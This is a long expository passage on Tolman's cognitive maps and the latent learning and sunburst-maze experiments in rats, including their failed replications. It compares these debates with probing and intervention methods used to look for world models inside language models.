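# Latent learning and cognitive maps in rats, and the search for world models in language models

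## What question do maze rats and language models share?

Edward C. Tolman (1886–1959) was an American psychologist who studied how rats learn mazes, mostly with his students at the University of California, Berkeley. He argued that a rat learning a maze builds a *cognitive map*, an internal record of how places relate to one another that it can use to follow routes it has never practised. His main opponents defended *stimulus-response theory*, which holds that learning consists of strengthening or weakening connections between stimuli, such as the sight of a junction, and responses, such as a right turn.

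Researchers have a similar disagreement about language models, computer programs that learn from large collections of text or other sequences to predict what comes next. Some think such a program only mimics surface patterns in its training data. Others think it may build a *world model*, an internal representation of the state or rules of whatever produced the data, which it uses to compute its outputs. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe both positions and complain that people use the key terms in different senses. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, a world model usually covers both the present state and the effects of actions, while Li and colleagues require only the present state.

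Language model researchers themselves draw the parallel with Tolman. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) start from the old proposal that animals build cognitive maps and ask whether language models form anything similar. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) ask whether small models that navigate grids use a map or a routine that depends on the path taken so far. The question remains open, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun for the view that standard language models lack world models in principle.

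Rats and language models present the same difficulty, because good performance after training does not by itself reveal what either has learned. Li and colleagues describe a program that predicts the next position in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far in a table. The program could predict perfectly, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. A rat that reaches the food without a mistake might likewise have stored only a sequence of turns.

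### The maze and the two stimulus-response schools

Tolman set out the dispute in "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", a lecture for a general audience at Berkeley that appeared in the *Psychological Review* in 1948. In the standard experiment, an experimenter put a hungry rat at the entrance of a maze, which had either walled alleys or raised tracks without walls. The rat wandered along parts of the correct path and into blind alleys until it came to a box with food, and ate. It had one trial every 24 hours. The experimenter counted each entry into a blind alley as an error, timed the run from start to food, and plotted the average errors and times for a group of rats each day. Both averages fell until the rats reached the food in a few seconds without entering any blind alleys.

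Psychologists agreed on these facts but disagreed about how to explain them. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, counts Edward Thorndike, Edwin Guthrie, Kenneth Spence and above all Clark Hull among the leading stimulus-response theorists. On their view, the rat learns to make a series of turns in response to the sights and surfaces of the maze. The sight of one junction triggers a right turn, which brings the rat to another junction, where the sight triggers a left turn. The rat needs no record of where the food is in relation to the entrance. Hull advised psychologists to picture the animal as a self-maintaining robot to avoid attributing human thoughts and feelings to it.

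What makes the correct connections grow stronger than the incorrect ones? Tolman divided the stimulus-response theorists into two schools on this point.

One school explained maze learning by the frequency with which a stimulus and a response occur together. Suppose the true path goes left at a junction and a blind alley goes right. A rat must go left at least once to reach the food, but it may or may not enter the blind alley on a given run. Over many runs, the stimuli at that junction therefore tend to coincide with a left turn more often than with a right turn. On this account, that is enough to strengthen the connection between those stimuli and the left turn, and food plays no direct part in the strengthening.

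The other school relied on *reinforcement*, an event such as food that follows a response and strengthens it or its connection to a stimulus. Hull thought food did this because it reduced a need. If a hungry rat hears a tone, presses a lever and gets food, the connection between tone and lever-press grows stronger. In a maze, correct turns lead to food sooner than turns into blind alleys, so the connections behind the correct turns grow stronger. Some in this school added that unpleasant results weaken the connections that precede them.

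The two accounts fit the ordinary learning curve equally well, but learning without any food would be hard to explain for a theorist who holds that reinforcement is necessary for learning. A frequency theorist could accept it, but if the learning did not show in the rat's running at the time, he would still have to explain why.

### Switchboard and map room

Tolman compared the stimulus-response view of the brain to a telephone switchboard, where calls come in from the sense organs, messages go out to the muscles, and learning changes which lines connect. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* treats his description of the animal, "helplessly" answering one stimulus after another, as a caricature. But the switchboard comparison was fair to Hull, at least, who stated in 1943 that the brain acts as "a kind of automatic switchboard" (quoted in Delmore, 2025, *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive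 Maps*).

Tolman instead compared the nervous system to a map control room. He proposed that it lets in only some stimuli and works them into a tentative map of routes, paths and surroundings, which then determines the response. A switchboard stores links from stimuli to movements, whereas Tolman's map, as Goodman explains, stores links from one stimulus to another, such as that this junction leads to that one, which leads to food. Because these links do not specify any movement, the same map could serve for several routes, but the theory must also explain how the animal gets from map to movement.

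Tolman distinguished a *strip map*, which connects the animal's position to the goal by a single path, from a *comprehensive map*, which covers a wider area and remains useful when the start or route changes. Either kind can be correct or incorrect. On the trained route, a rat with an accurate map of either kind would run the same way as a rat with a well-practised chain of responses. Experimenters can tell these rats apart only by changing the maze. In a *detour test*, for instance, they block or alter the practised route, so that only wider knowledge of the layout helps.

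Goodman describes a cross-shaped maze in which a rat always starts from the north arm and always finds food in the west arm. The rat can succeed by turning right at the centre or by heading for the place where the food is, and an observer cannot tell which it is doing. The experimenter then starts the rat from the south arm. A right turn now leads east, so a rat heading for the food's old location must turn left. This one changed trial distinguishes two strategies that would look the same however long training continued.

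Psychologists and philosophers commonly read Tolman as claiming that rats carry map-like representations in their heads. Delmore argues instead that the map was a metaphor, sometimes an actual diagram, for causal relations between an animal's circumstances and its behaviour. He points out that Tolman hardly mentioned maps again in his career, and that in 1959 Tolman still described his notions of what happens between stimulus and response as an aid to his own thinking. But in 1948 Tolman did write of a map established in the rat's brain, which is difficult to square with a purely instrumental reading. *Ambivalent Tolman* concludes that modern cognitive readings are anachronistic for his early work, but that his ambiguous prose helped to invite them.

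### Learning and performance

The *learning-performance distinction* is the difference between what an animal or model has acquired and what it currently does. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use "learning" only for fairly permanent changes that support later recall and use in new situations. "Performance" is what an observer can measure during or right after practice, and it may rise or fall for temporary reasons.

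Their example is a person who moves to a new city and takes the bus to work because she is nervous about driving. She sees the same streets every day, but nothing in her behaviour shows that she is learning the route, since a passenger doesn't need to know it. When she later has to drive to work herself, she shows that she knows the way. This is *latent learning*, learning that does not show in performance until there is a reason to use it. The Berkeley experiments that made the term famous gave rats a reason by putting food in a maze they had already explored without food.

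Tolman's opponents also accepted the distinction between learning and performance. Soderstrom and Bjork note that Hull separated the habit strength of a response from its momentary tendency to occur, and that B. F. Skinner, another leading behaviourist, drew a comparable line between a reflex's reserve and its current strength. So evidence that a rat has learned more than it has shown does not yet favour the map. The rat could have stored connections between stimuli and responses that affect its behaviour only when hunger or food activates them. Tolman also needed evidence about the form of what the rat had stored.

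### What happens inside a sequence model

A language model takes its input as *tokens*. These are words or pieces of words in ordinary text, and they can be single moves in a model of a game. Most such models learn by *next-token prediction*, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes as predicting each token from the context that precedes it. For a sequence of tokens x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, the model estimates the probability of the whole as a product:

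p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the earlier ones. During training, an automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the tokens that actually came next and adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its computations, to make those tokens more probable. The procedure doesn't explicitly train the model to represent a board, a street plan or a family tree. If such a representation forms, it forms because it helps prediction or as a by-product.

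Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Qin and colleagues explain that a transformer gives each token an initial vector (an ordered list of numbers) and then updates the vectors through a sequence of *layers*. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention retrieves information from earlier positions in the text. The final step uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one position, and in a large model it may contain several thousand numbers.

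A language model's weights are the lasting product of its learning and stay fixed after training. The model computes its activations afresh for every input, so they are closer to the state of a rat's brain during a single run through the maze.

### Reading a square and changing it

A small language model could be trained on thousands of written games of noughts and crosses, with the squares numbered 1 to 9 and each game written as a list of moves such as 5, 1, 9. The model never receives a picture of the board. A researcher might ask whether its activations still encode whether square 1 is empty or holds a nought or a cross.

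For this she trains a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that predicts a chosen property from activations. She runs the model on many games, saves the activation after the latest move in each, and records whether square 1 is occupied. She fits the probe to some of these pairs and tests it on games she held back. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and adds a constant. A total above zero means "occupied".

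Suppose the activation has four numbers, (0.2, −1.5, 0.9, 0.4), and the fitted probe has the coefficients (0, −2, 1, 0) and the constant −1. The total is 3 + 0.9 − 1 = 2.9, so the probe classifies square 1 as occupied. If the probe classifies the square correctly in nearly all of the games not used to fit it, the researcher has shown that the activations contain the information and that a simple rule can extract it.

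The rule has to be simple because a sufficiently powerful probe might compute the board from the list of moves alone, and we would then learn little about the model from its success. Li and colleagues therefore restrict probes in advance to some simple class of functions, and require that no function of the corresponding simple class can compute the property directly from the input. The toy case fails this second requirement, since square 1 is occupied exactly when the number 1 appears in the list of moves, and a linear rule can check that without the model. In Othello, the game used in the best-known experiment of this kind, the board is harder to compute from the moves because later moves turn over discs already on the board.

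Even a good probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To find out, the researcher makes an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Subtracting the probe's coefficients from the activation gives (0.2, 0.5, −0.1, 0.4). The probe's total is now −1 − 0.1 − 1 = −2.1, which means "empty". The researcher puts the altered activation back and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Before the change, a model trained on legal games should have given almost no probability to a move on square 1. If the later layers rely on the information she changed, that probability should now rise, and the model should still treat the other occupied squares as occupied.

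The prediction has to be this specific because a crude enough change to the activations will disturb the output whatever they represent. If the output doesn't change, the probe may have found information that later layers don't use, or the same information may also be stored somewhere the researcher didn't alter. Interventions don't require a probe. Qin and colleagues build "mosaics" by replacing part of the activations for one text with activations recorded from another, then ask the model a question.

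### Two directions of inference

Tolman could move the food, block a path or turn the whole apparatus round, but he could only infer what was inside the rat from where it went. His critics thought this reasoning was circular. Sharp (2024), in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, reports their complaint that flexible behaviour served as proof that the animal had a map, while the map seemed to be defined only as whatever made flexible behaviour possible. The way to avoid this circularity is to specify the map precisely enough that it rules out some choices in a maze the rat has not yet encountered.

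Tolman had to argue from his rats' behaviour that they had a map. Researchers who study language models can record every activation, run the same input again with a single number altered, and compare the outputs. When a probe succeeds, they have found something that looks like a map, but they still have to show that the model's behaviour depends on it.

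## What did the latent learning experiments show?

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, at Berkeley, published the experiment that gave latent learning its name. He ran three groups of hungry rats, one trial a day, through an alley maze with six choices between the true path and a blind alley. Doors closed behind the rats so they could not turn back. One group found food in the end box from the first day, another from the third day, and the last from the seventh. Until they found food there, the other two groups ate only in their home cages, about two hours after each run.

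These rats hardly seemed to learn while the end box was empty. In a critical review of the literature, *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* ("Learning without reinforcement"), James Croake (1973) reports that the rats that found no food until the seventh day entered as many blind alleys on that day as on the first. Once they had found food, their errors fell almost immediately to about the level of the rats that had found it from the start.

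Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a longer maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group found food at the end of the maze on each of 17 days, a second group never did, and a third found it only from day 11 on. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook summary of the data, reports that the never-rewarded rats improved only a little, while the late-rewarded rats improved dramatically on day 12. From that day on, the late-rewarded rats did as well as those that had found food every day, according to another Macmillan summary, *Latent learning of a maze*. Ormrod (2008) says they did even better.

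### From a drop in errors to hidden learning

On day 11 the late-rewarded rats reached the food only at the end of the maze, so it could not have affected their errors on that run. Before day 12, they had eaten in the maze only once.

That single meal cannot explain all of the late-rewarded rats' improvement, so they must have learned something before they found any food. The always-rewarded rats also had a first meal in the maze, on day 1, and their errors fell only gradually afterwards. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the always-rewarded rats made ten errors on day 1, nine on day 2 and three by day 12, while the late-rewarded rats made nine on day 11 and three on day 12. One meal would then have removed one error for the always-rewarded rats and six for the late-rewarded rats, which had already run the maze eleven times.

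The never-rewarded rats had just as many runs as the late-rewarded rats but showed no sudden drop in errors, so the late-rewarded rats' improvement wasn't simply the result of having run the maze a dozen times. Excitement about food doesn't explain it either. An excited rat may run faster, but it still has to know which alleys are blind to avoid them.

The poor performance of the unrewarded rats was hard to explain on Guthrie's theory, which held that a response becomes connected to a stimulus simply by occurring close to it in time, with or without food. Guthrie never dealt with these experiments, but Philip Jensen's doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), works out what Guthrie's theory would imply. Because of Blodgett's doors, every rat eventually left each junction by the correct turn, which on Guthrie's principles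 should have built up the correct chain of turns equally fast with and without food.

So the late-rewarded rats had learned more than their behavior showed before they were rewarded. But some reinforcement may have helped them learn it, and Tolman's critics focused on that possibility.

### Was there really no reinforcement?

The rats that were never rewarded in Tolman and Honzik's experiment still improved a little. Philip Jensen thinks the learning in such experiments was never entirely hidden. He cites B. Reynolds's 1945 repetition of Blodgett's experiment as evidence that performance improves even before food appears, and notes that rats can learn to avoid blind alleys in as little as fifteen minutes.

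In 1951, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl used a copy of Blodgett's maze to test whether rats would learn to avoid blind alleys without a food reward. As Croake describes the study, rats that had gone 28 hours without food explored the maze for two days, with nothing in it to eat or drink. When the rats later started from the entrance, they avoided the blind alleys significantly more often than chance would predict. MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that escaping a dead end was itself the reinforcement. If they were right, each "unrewarded" run had slightly strengthened the rats' tendency to make the correct turns, and the food on day 11 only brought out an existing difference.

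Another possible reinforcement was removal from the maze. After each run, the experimenter took the rat out of the end box and returned it to its home cage, which the rat may well have found rewarding. Since removal always happened in the same box, it could have strengthened the turns leading there, just as food would. Croake makes this criticism of a 1950 study by Spence, Bergmann and Lippitt, and it applies equally to Blodgett's rats, which went back to the cage where they would later eat. The rats went on entering blind alleys for ten days, which suggests that removal wasn't much of a reward. But a reinforcement theorist could still hold that it was strong enough to build a habit, though too weak to make a rat hurry.

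Tolman and Honzik's famous graph combines groups from two studies they published in 1930, one on degrees of hunger and reward and one on introducing and removing reward. Robert Jensen (2006) points out in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps* that two of the groups come from the first study and one from the second. Differences between the studies in the rats or their handling could have affected the comparison. This matters most for the claim that the late-rewarded rats equalled or overtook the always-rewarded ones, and less for the sudden drop between day 11 and day 12, which occurred within a single group.

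Even within one study, the control groups were not ideal. Philip Jensen observes that rats fed from the first trial onward differ from unrewarded rats in several ways by the time the experimenter compares them, including their hunger and their experience of the maze. Running the control rats through another maze can't solve this, because what they learn there may interfere with what they must learn later.

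Blodgett's basic result did not always replicate. Reynolds in 1945, and Meehl and MacCorquodale a few years later, repeated his procedure without success. Croake suggests that the food made the difference. Blodgett had given his rats wet mash, which relieved both hunger and thirst, whereas both repetitions used dry food. Reynolds's rats had also run in other mazes before. These are reasonable guesses, but psychologists made them after seeing the results.

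### Rats left to explore

Some experimenters avoided the problem of removal by dropping the daily run. In 1931 G. W. Haney let hungry rats live in a maze for 72 hours spread over four nights and fed them in their cages by day. His control rats spent the same nights in a plain rectangular alley. When both groups later ran the maze for food, the rats that had lived in the maze at first made half as many errors as the controls and, by Croake's account, continued to make fewer errors through 18 days of trials.

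In 1940, Claude Buxton went further by putting rats into a 12-unit maze at various points over three nights and taking them out at various points, so that removal couldn't favour the route to the end box. He then placed each rat, now hungry, in the end box, let it eat a few mouthfuls, and moved it to the entrance. None of the rats had ever run from the entrance to food in this maze, yet those that had explored it did better than the controls. It is hard to attribute this difference to being lifted out of the maze.

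John Seward used a simpler T-maze in 1949. His rats explored it for half an hour on each of three days and briefly on the fourth. He then fed each rat in one of the two end boxes and put it at the start. Most of the rats that had explored went to the box where they had been fed, while rats without that experience chose at chance level. In a second experiment, he deprived some rats of the cues inside the maze by exchanging the boxes, and others of the cues outside it by covering the alleys with cloth. Both groups fell to chance level. Whatever the rats had learned depended on both the look or feel of the boxes and the surrounding room.

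Tolman and Henry Gleitman rewarded rats during training, but equally on both sides of a T-maze. Over several days each rat visited both boxes nine times and always found food. The experimenters then carried the boxes to another room, fed the rat in one and gave it an electric shock in the other. Two hours later they put the boxes back in place and let the rat choose. Of 25 rats, 22 turned away from the box where they had been shocked. Habits formed at the junction could not explain this preference, because training had rewarded both turns equally and neither had ever led to a shock. The rats must have linked each turn with the box it led to.

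This study comes closer than the famous graph to showing what rats store, although it is not evidence that they learn without reinforcement. Seward's first experiment has a similar advantage over the graph, because his rats learned where the food was without having just run to it.

### Rats that wanted neither food nor water

Tolman thought the best experiment was one that Spence, one of his main opponents, ran with Ronald Lippitt at the University of Iowa. They used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats ate and drank their fill before each day's trials but still ran, apparently because the experimenters put them in a cage with other rats at the end of each run. For seven days, each rat made four runs a day, two to each side.

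Spence and Lippitt then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run the hungry rats mostly went left and the thirsty rats mostly went right, and both tendencies were statistically significant. Croake adds that the experimenters deliberately made the rats that had preferred the food side thirsty and those that had preferred the water side hungry, so a habit of turning one way would have led them to the wrong side. But when the experimenters reversed the two needs the next day, the rats failed to switch sides. They had just found what they wanted on one side, which may have outweighed what they knew about the other.

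Tolman acknowledged that the rats in this experiment did have a reward, which was getting back to their companions. They got it on both sides, so it could explain why they ran at all, but not why hungry rats went one way and thirsty rats the other.

Other laboratories mostly got the same result. Meehl and MacCorquodale gave sated rats 40 trials in a T-maze with an extra turn at each end, and in the test the rats chose correctly more often than chance. In 1951 Donald Thistlethwaite, who also wrote the main review of this literature, ran sated rats through a Y-maze with wet mash on one side. Some of the rats found mash on only half of their runs to that side. When tested after 22 hours without food, these rats chose the correct side as often as the rats that had found mash every time. This is hard to explain if each encounter with the food strengthened a habit.

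In 1947, however, Howard Kendler found no significant effect when he made sated rats hungry or thirsty in a T-maze with food at one end and water at the other. He had only 12 rats, and Croake thinks that was too few for the result to reach significance. Irving Maltzman also failed to show the effect in a study that put a companion rat at the end of each arm. The companions may have distracted the rats from the food and water.

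### Thirsty rats that ignored the food

If rats learn a map of a maze as they explore it, a thirsty rat that keeps coming across food should know where to find it when hungry. Spence and Lippitt reported in 1946 that their rats did not. They trained thirsty rats in a Y-maze with water on one side and food on the other, until about 95% of the rats chose the water. When the experimenters made the rats hungry instead of thirsty, the rats kept going to the water side. Kendler also got a negative result with thirsty rats in 1947. Kendler and H. C. Mencher got another in 1948, even though they had put four dishes of food on one side of the maze.

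These rats had learned in training to run to the water, and that strong habit might have masked what they knew. Gleitman tried to avoid this problem by training thirsty rats in a maze with food on one side and nothing on the other. When the rats were later made hungry, they tended to go to the food side, but not significantly more often than chance would predict. A habit of running to water can't explain that result, because there was no water in the maze.

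Edward Walker had more success in 1951. He trained thirsty rats until 95% chose the water side, much as Spence and Lippitt had done, and then kept them thirsty for seven more days with no water in the maze. By the end they were choosing each side half the time. When he made them hungry, they went to the food side significantly more often than to the other side. They had therefore learned where the food was, but their habit of going to the water had hidden that learning. Richard Christie found that rats trained while hungry could use what they had learned about water once they became thirsty, but rats trained while thirsty could not use what they had learned about food once they became hungry. Rats with some earlier experience of exploring and of both hunger and thirst could do both.

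Defenders of the map had an excuse for nearly every failure, such as dry food, too few animals, too much thirst or doors that frustrated the rats. Needing a new excuse for each bad result weakens a theory, but Walker and Christie ran further experiments to test the excuses, which came out as predicted. Gleitman's maze results are harder to explain away. At the very least, rats do not automatically store whatever they pass in a form they can use later.

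### Counting the results

Thistlethwaite's review appeared in 1951 and sorted the experiments into four designs. Philip Jensen counted 76 references in it and at least 30 more studies in the six years that followed. He places Thistlethwaite with Tolman among the cognitive theorists. Croake later used the same four designs and listed the studies that he considered positive and negative for each, including some that appeared after Thistlethwaite's review. His lists contain the following numbers of studies:

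| Training | Change before the test | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs through a maze with no food, or hardly any | Food appears at the end | 6 | 2 |
| Free exploration of an empty maze | Food appears | 9 | 2 |
| Runs by sated rats past food or water | The rats become hungry or thirsty | 6 | 2 |
| Runs by hungry or thirsty rats past something they don't need | The rats come to need it | 6 | 11 |

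The totals are 27 positive and 17 negative studies, with most of the negative results coming from the design with hungry or thirsty rats. These totals are only a rough guide. Croake counts a 1946 exploration study by Karn and Porter as positive and Gleitman's study as negative, although both found differences in the predicted direction that were not significant. Small samples also make the totals less reliable, because an experiment with a dozen rats can easily miss a real effect.

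Philip Jensen and Croake agreed that free exploration gave the clearest evidence, but they disagreed about what it showed. Croake concluded that learning without reward was real and that the results favoured the cognitive theorists. Jensen suspected that the rats had mainly learned to avoid dead ends. He was testing a theory by his supervisor, M. R. Denny, that a rat confined in a blind alley stops responding to the cues there and comes to avoid them, but is still attracted to the true path. According to the theory, this is why the rat seems to already know the way when food appears.

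Jensen built a maze of connected hexagons, which he could change with movable blocks, and ran three experiments with 77 rats in all. In each, some rats explored the large maze for six hours over two days while control rats stayed in a small one. He took the rats out from wherever they were, so removal didn't favour any route. In the first experiment, the large maze had one true path and several blind alleys. The explorers later did significantly better than the controls at finding food, and Jensen accepted that a reinforcement theory would have trouble explaining this.

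In the second experiment, he blocked off the blind alleys during exploration, so the rats could walk only along the true path. When he opened the blind alleys for the test, the rats that had explored did no better than the controls. In the third, he removed all the blocks, which left a network with many routes and no dead ends, and exploring again gave no advantage. He thought this result counted against Tolman, because a rat that had mapped the network should have had an advantage in reaching the food.

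These results seriously challenge the idea that exploring rats learn the general layout, but they are not decisive. Jensen thought the design of the second experiment was unclear, and its rats met blind alleys in the test that they had never been able to enter before. In the third, exploring may have given the rats little advantage because there were many possible routes. In both experiments, his argument depends on finding no difference between small groups.

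### What textbooks overstate

Introductory textbooks seldom mention these complications. Robert Jensen reviewed how 48 of them, published between 1948 and 2004, covered latent learning and found several persistent errors. The most basic, which is still easy to find, is the claim that the experiments proved beyond doubt that learning doesn't require reinforcement. Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning*, an online course text, credits Tolman with showing that "learning can occur even without reinforcement". Blodgett, Tolman and Honzik showed that rats learn without food in the maze, but their rats still escaped from blind alleys, left the maze at the end of each run and ate at home, all of which could have reinforced learning.

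Jensen also objects to the claim that behavioural theories could not account for the results. Meehl, MacCorquodale and Denny all offered behavioural explanations, and Hull changed his theory to accommodate the findings, though these explanations may be worse than Tolman's. Jensen also thinks some textbooks are mistaken to present Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who believed that all learning requires reinforcement. In *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, Abramson (2013) complains more broadly that introductory textbooks present only the most extreme behaviourist positions.

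The last error Robert Jensen lists is accepting the cognitive map without question as the only possible explanation. Tolman and Honzik's experiment does not rule out other explanations, even if there were no hidden rewards. On day 12 the late-rewarded rats ran from the same entrance to the same end box as on the previous eleven days, so a remembered sequence of turns would have worked as well as a map.

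## Did rats find routes they had never been taught?

Latent learning alone doesn't show that a rat has a map, so Tolman also needed a detour test. If a rat's usual route is blocked and it chooses a path to the food that it has never walked, practice on that path can't explain the choice.

Tolman had long written that a trained rat "expects" food at a certain place. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946), Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish admitted that if this meant only that a hungry rat runs down its practised path, their theory differed from stimulus-response theory only in vocabulary. They proposed a stricter definition, under which a rat expects food at a location if, when the practised path is blocked and several others are open, it takes the one that points straight to that location. They then tested whether any rats did this.

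### The sunburst maze

They used 56 female rats that had recently spent 18 days learning another maze. The new apparatus was a round table, three feet across, with narrow raised paths attached. A rat started on a short path, crossed the table and entered an alley with wooden walls on the far side. It then turned left, right and right again onto a five-foot straight that led to the food. A desk lamp, the only light in the room, stood six inches behind the food box and shone back down the straight.

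Training took twelve trials over four nights. In the early trials the experimenters put the rat in the food box or partway along the route, so each rat ran the whole route only five times. On the fifth night they blocked the end of the alley and took away the food box and the rest of the route. They attached 18 new paths radiating from the table, numbered from the right. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

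Each rat had one trial of up to six minutes. The rats went into the alley, found it blocked, came back and explored, usually going a foot or so along several paths before they ran to the end of one. This took three and a half minutes on average. Three rats never chose a path. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) chose path 6. Nine (17%) chose path 1, the furthest to the right, which was the next most popular. Only about 9% chose path 9 or 10, on either side of the blocked alley, although a rat with a habit of running into the alley should have preferred those.

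If the rats had chosen at random among the twelve long paths, four or five would have taken path 6. Nineteen did, which is far too many for chance, so something about that path or its direction must have attracted them. Tolman argued in his 1948 lecture that the rats had a comprehensive map and not just a strip map of the practised route. By his group's own definition, though, the other 34 rats did not expect food at the old location. Tolman and colleagues thought a few more days of training would have taught these rats where the food was.

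The popularity of path 1 may be partly due to the scoring. The room was too small for six of the paths on the left to be full length, and the experimenters did not count choices of these short paths. Eight rats ran down one of them first, and four of those eight later chose path 1. Without these four, the count for path 1 is five rats, about the number expected by chance.

### The lamp behind the food box

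Because the lamp stood almost exactly where the food had been, the rats may just have run towards it. Tolman and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agreed that the rats needed the lamp, since an animal can judge its position only relative to something else, but denied that the rats had merely learned to approach it. During training the rats had faced the lamp head-on as they ran down the last straight, whereas from path 6 it was 50 degrees to one side. If those two views were similar enough to produce the same response, the views from paths 5 and 7, at 40 and 60 degrees, should have produced it too, but only five rats chose either of those paths.

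This reply is also a problem for the map explanation. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, notes that the new paths looked alike and were only 10 degrees apart. Paths 5 and 7 also led close to the food's old location, so rats with an ordinary, slightly inaccurate map should have chosen them fairly often. The map explanation therefore has about as much difficulty as the lamp explanation in accounting for why so few rats chose the paths on either side of path 6.

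Moving the lamp before the test would have helped separate the two explanations, but Tolman and colleagues left it where it was. In a follow-up published in 1948, Ritchie trained 50 rats to find food on one side of the room, half on the left and half on the right, with a light above the food and another above the matching spot on the opposite side. He then rotated the start by 180 degrees, so that a rat that had learned to turn left for food now had to turn right.

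Duvelle and Grieves (2026) report in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* that 24 of the 42 rats that chose a path took the outermost one on the side where the food had been. These rats were not just repeating their practised turn, which would have taken them to the wrong side. But the rats showed no preference for the path that led to the food's exact location. They may also have been using a simpler guide than a map. In his doctoral thesis, Ritchie reported that one wall of the room was lit, and that his rats preferred no particular path without this cue.

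### Repeating the experiment

The first attempt to repeat the sunburst experiment failed. In 1947 Gentry, Brown and Kaplan copied the maze and the training, but made all 18 paths the same length. Kim reports that none of their rats took path 6, and 37.5% took one of the two paths beside the blocked alley. Gentry's team also tested Tolman's suggestion about training by adding nine trials. On the last day of training, every rat ran straight to the food, but in the test 30% took a path beside the alley and again none took path 6. Moving the lamp or using a much brighter bulb did not change the general pattern.

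In 1958 Birch and Korn put back the short paths on the left, in case those had mattered. In one of their groups, only seven of 12 rats chose a path within six minutes, and none of those seven chose path 5, 6 or 7. More than half the times that a rat stepped fully onto a path, it was one of the four nearest the alley. After 20 more training trials, the lamp had more influence. When it was on the left instead of the right, all the final choices were to the left of the alley, though Duvelle and Grieves find no significant preference for the paths that led to the lamp itself.

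In 1948 Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats for 11 days in a maze with eight junctions, to be sure that the rats had mastered the route before testing them. By the end, the rats averaged about one error in three runs. The route began on the side of the table away from the food and lamp and curved round to them. When the experimenters blocked it, 52.5% of the rats took one of the neighbouring paths, which led away from the food and lamp. Only 5% took the path straight to the food.

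Some later studies seem more favourable to Tolman, but each has a complication. In 1967 Young, Greenberg, Paton and Jane put a roof and walls on the maze so that the rats could not see out. The rats tended to choose paths on the food's side, and four blind rats preferred the shortcut. But the training route had more right turns than left turns, and the rats stopped favouring the right when the experimenters equalised the turns and made the last one a left. In 1979 Harley found that 12 of 17 rats took the shortcut in a smaller maze, where it was also one of the two paths next to the trained one. In a second group only 15 of 34 took it, and most of the others took the path on the other side of the trained one. In 2004 Muir and Taube tested four rats 16 times in all. The rats took the shortcut first only once, when two would be expected by chance.

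Duvelle and Grieves counted 47 experiments in 13 published studies, including the original and some with monkeys or people. The subjects preferred the shortcut at an above-chance rate in 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred a path next to the trained one, and in 26% they had no clear preference. The designs differ too much for us to infer from the 17% how often a rat will take a shortcut. The figure is probably not an underestimate, though, because Duvelle and Grieves counted ties in favour of the shortcut and think researchers have left some failures unpublished.

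The rats often chose neighbouring paths, perhaps to get round the block and rejoin the known route. David Olton, a psychologist who studied spatial memory in rats, argued in 1979 that this was more reasonable than heading for the food by an unknown path. Rats with this plan should have preferred whichever neighbouring path was more likely to meet the old route, but Duvelle and Grieves found no such preference across the experiments. They think many of the animals were repeating the response of running forward from the table.

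### People in the same maze

People don't do much better. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) tested people in a virtual version of the maze. When the lamp stayed above the goal, four of 20 people chose path 6, more than chose any other path. Under even lighting with no lamp, one of 20 chose it, and seven took a path beside the blocked alley. Wilson and Wilson moved the lamp by 90 degrees before testing a third group, and they report that this group favoured neither the old goal nor the lamp's new position. They conclude that walking a winding route does not automatically give people a unified picture of it, and that a cue close to the goal helps, though the second conclusion rests on a difference of three people.

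Doner and colleagues found clearer signs that people follow the lamp in *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning* (2023). In three virtual experiments, people mostly either kept to the learned route as closely as they could or headed for the light. Neither adding distant landmarks nor giving people more of the bodily sensations of walking helped.

So the lamp influences people more than it does rats. Most repetitions with rats that included a lamp found no convincing preference for the path to the food, so the lamp alone is unlikely to explain the original result, though it may have helped Tolman's rats in combination with something else. Duvelle and Grieves considered the rats' breeding, sex and earlier maze experience, the scoring, and scent left on the paths, but found that none satisfactorily explains the difference. They also suggest that the rats may have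 been drawn towards their home cages, though nobody recorded where the cages stood during the sunburst test. About a year later, Ritchie found in Tolman's laboratory that rats in another maze used their cages to orient themselves, and that their performance changed dramatically when he removed the cages.

The failures do not show that rats lack maps. Offering a new route means changing the maze, which may frighten the rats or make them want to explore. The rats could also see that the food box had gone, so they had little reason to go there. Duvelle and Grieves note that all three groups of Wilson and Wilson's participants could point to the goal after the test, including those who had rarely taken the path to it. People can evidently know where something is without choosing the shortcut, and the same distinction between learning and performance applies to rats. The sunburst maze is a poor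 test of whether rats have maps, whether or not they take the shortcut.

### Places and turns

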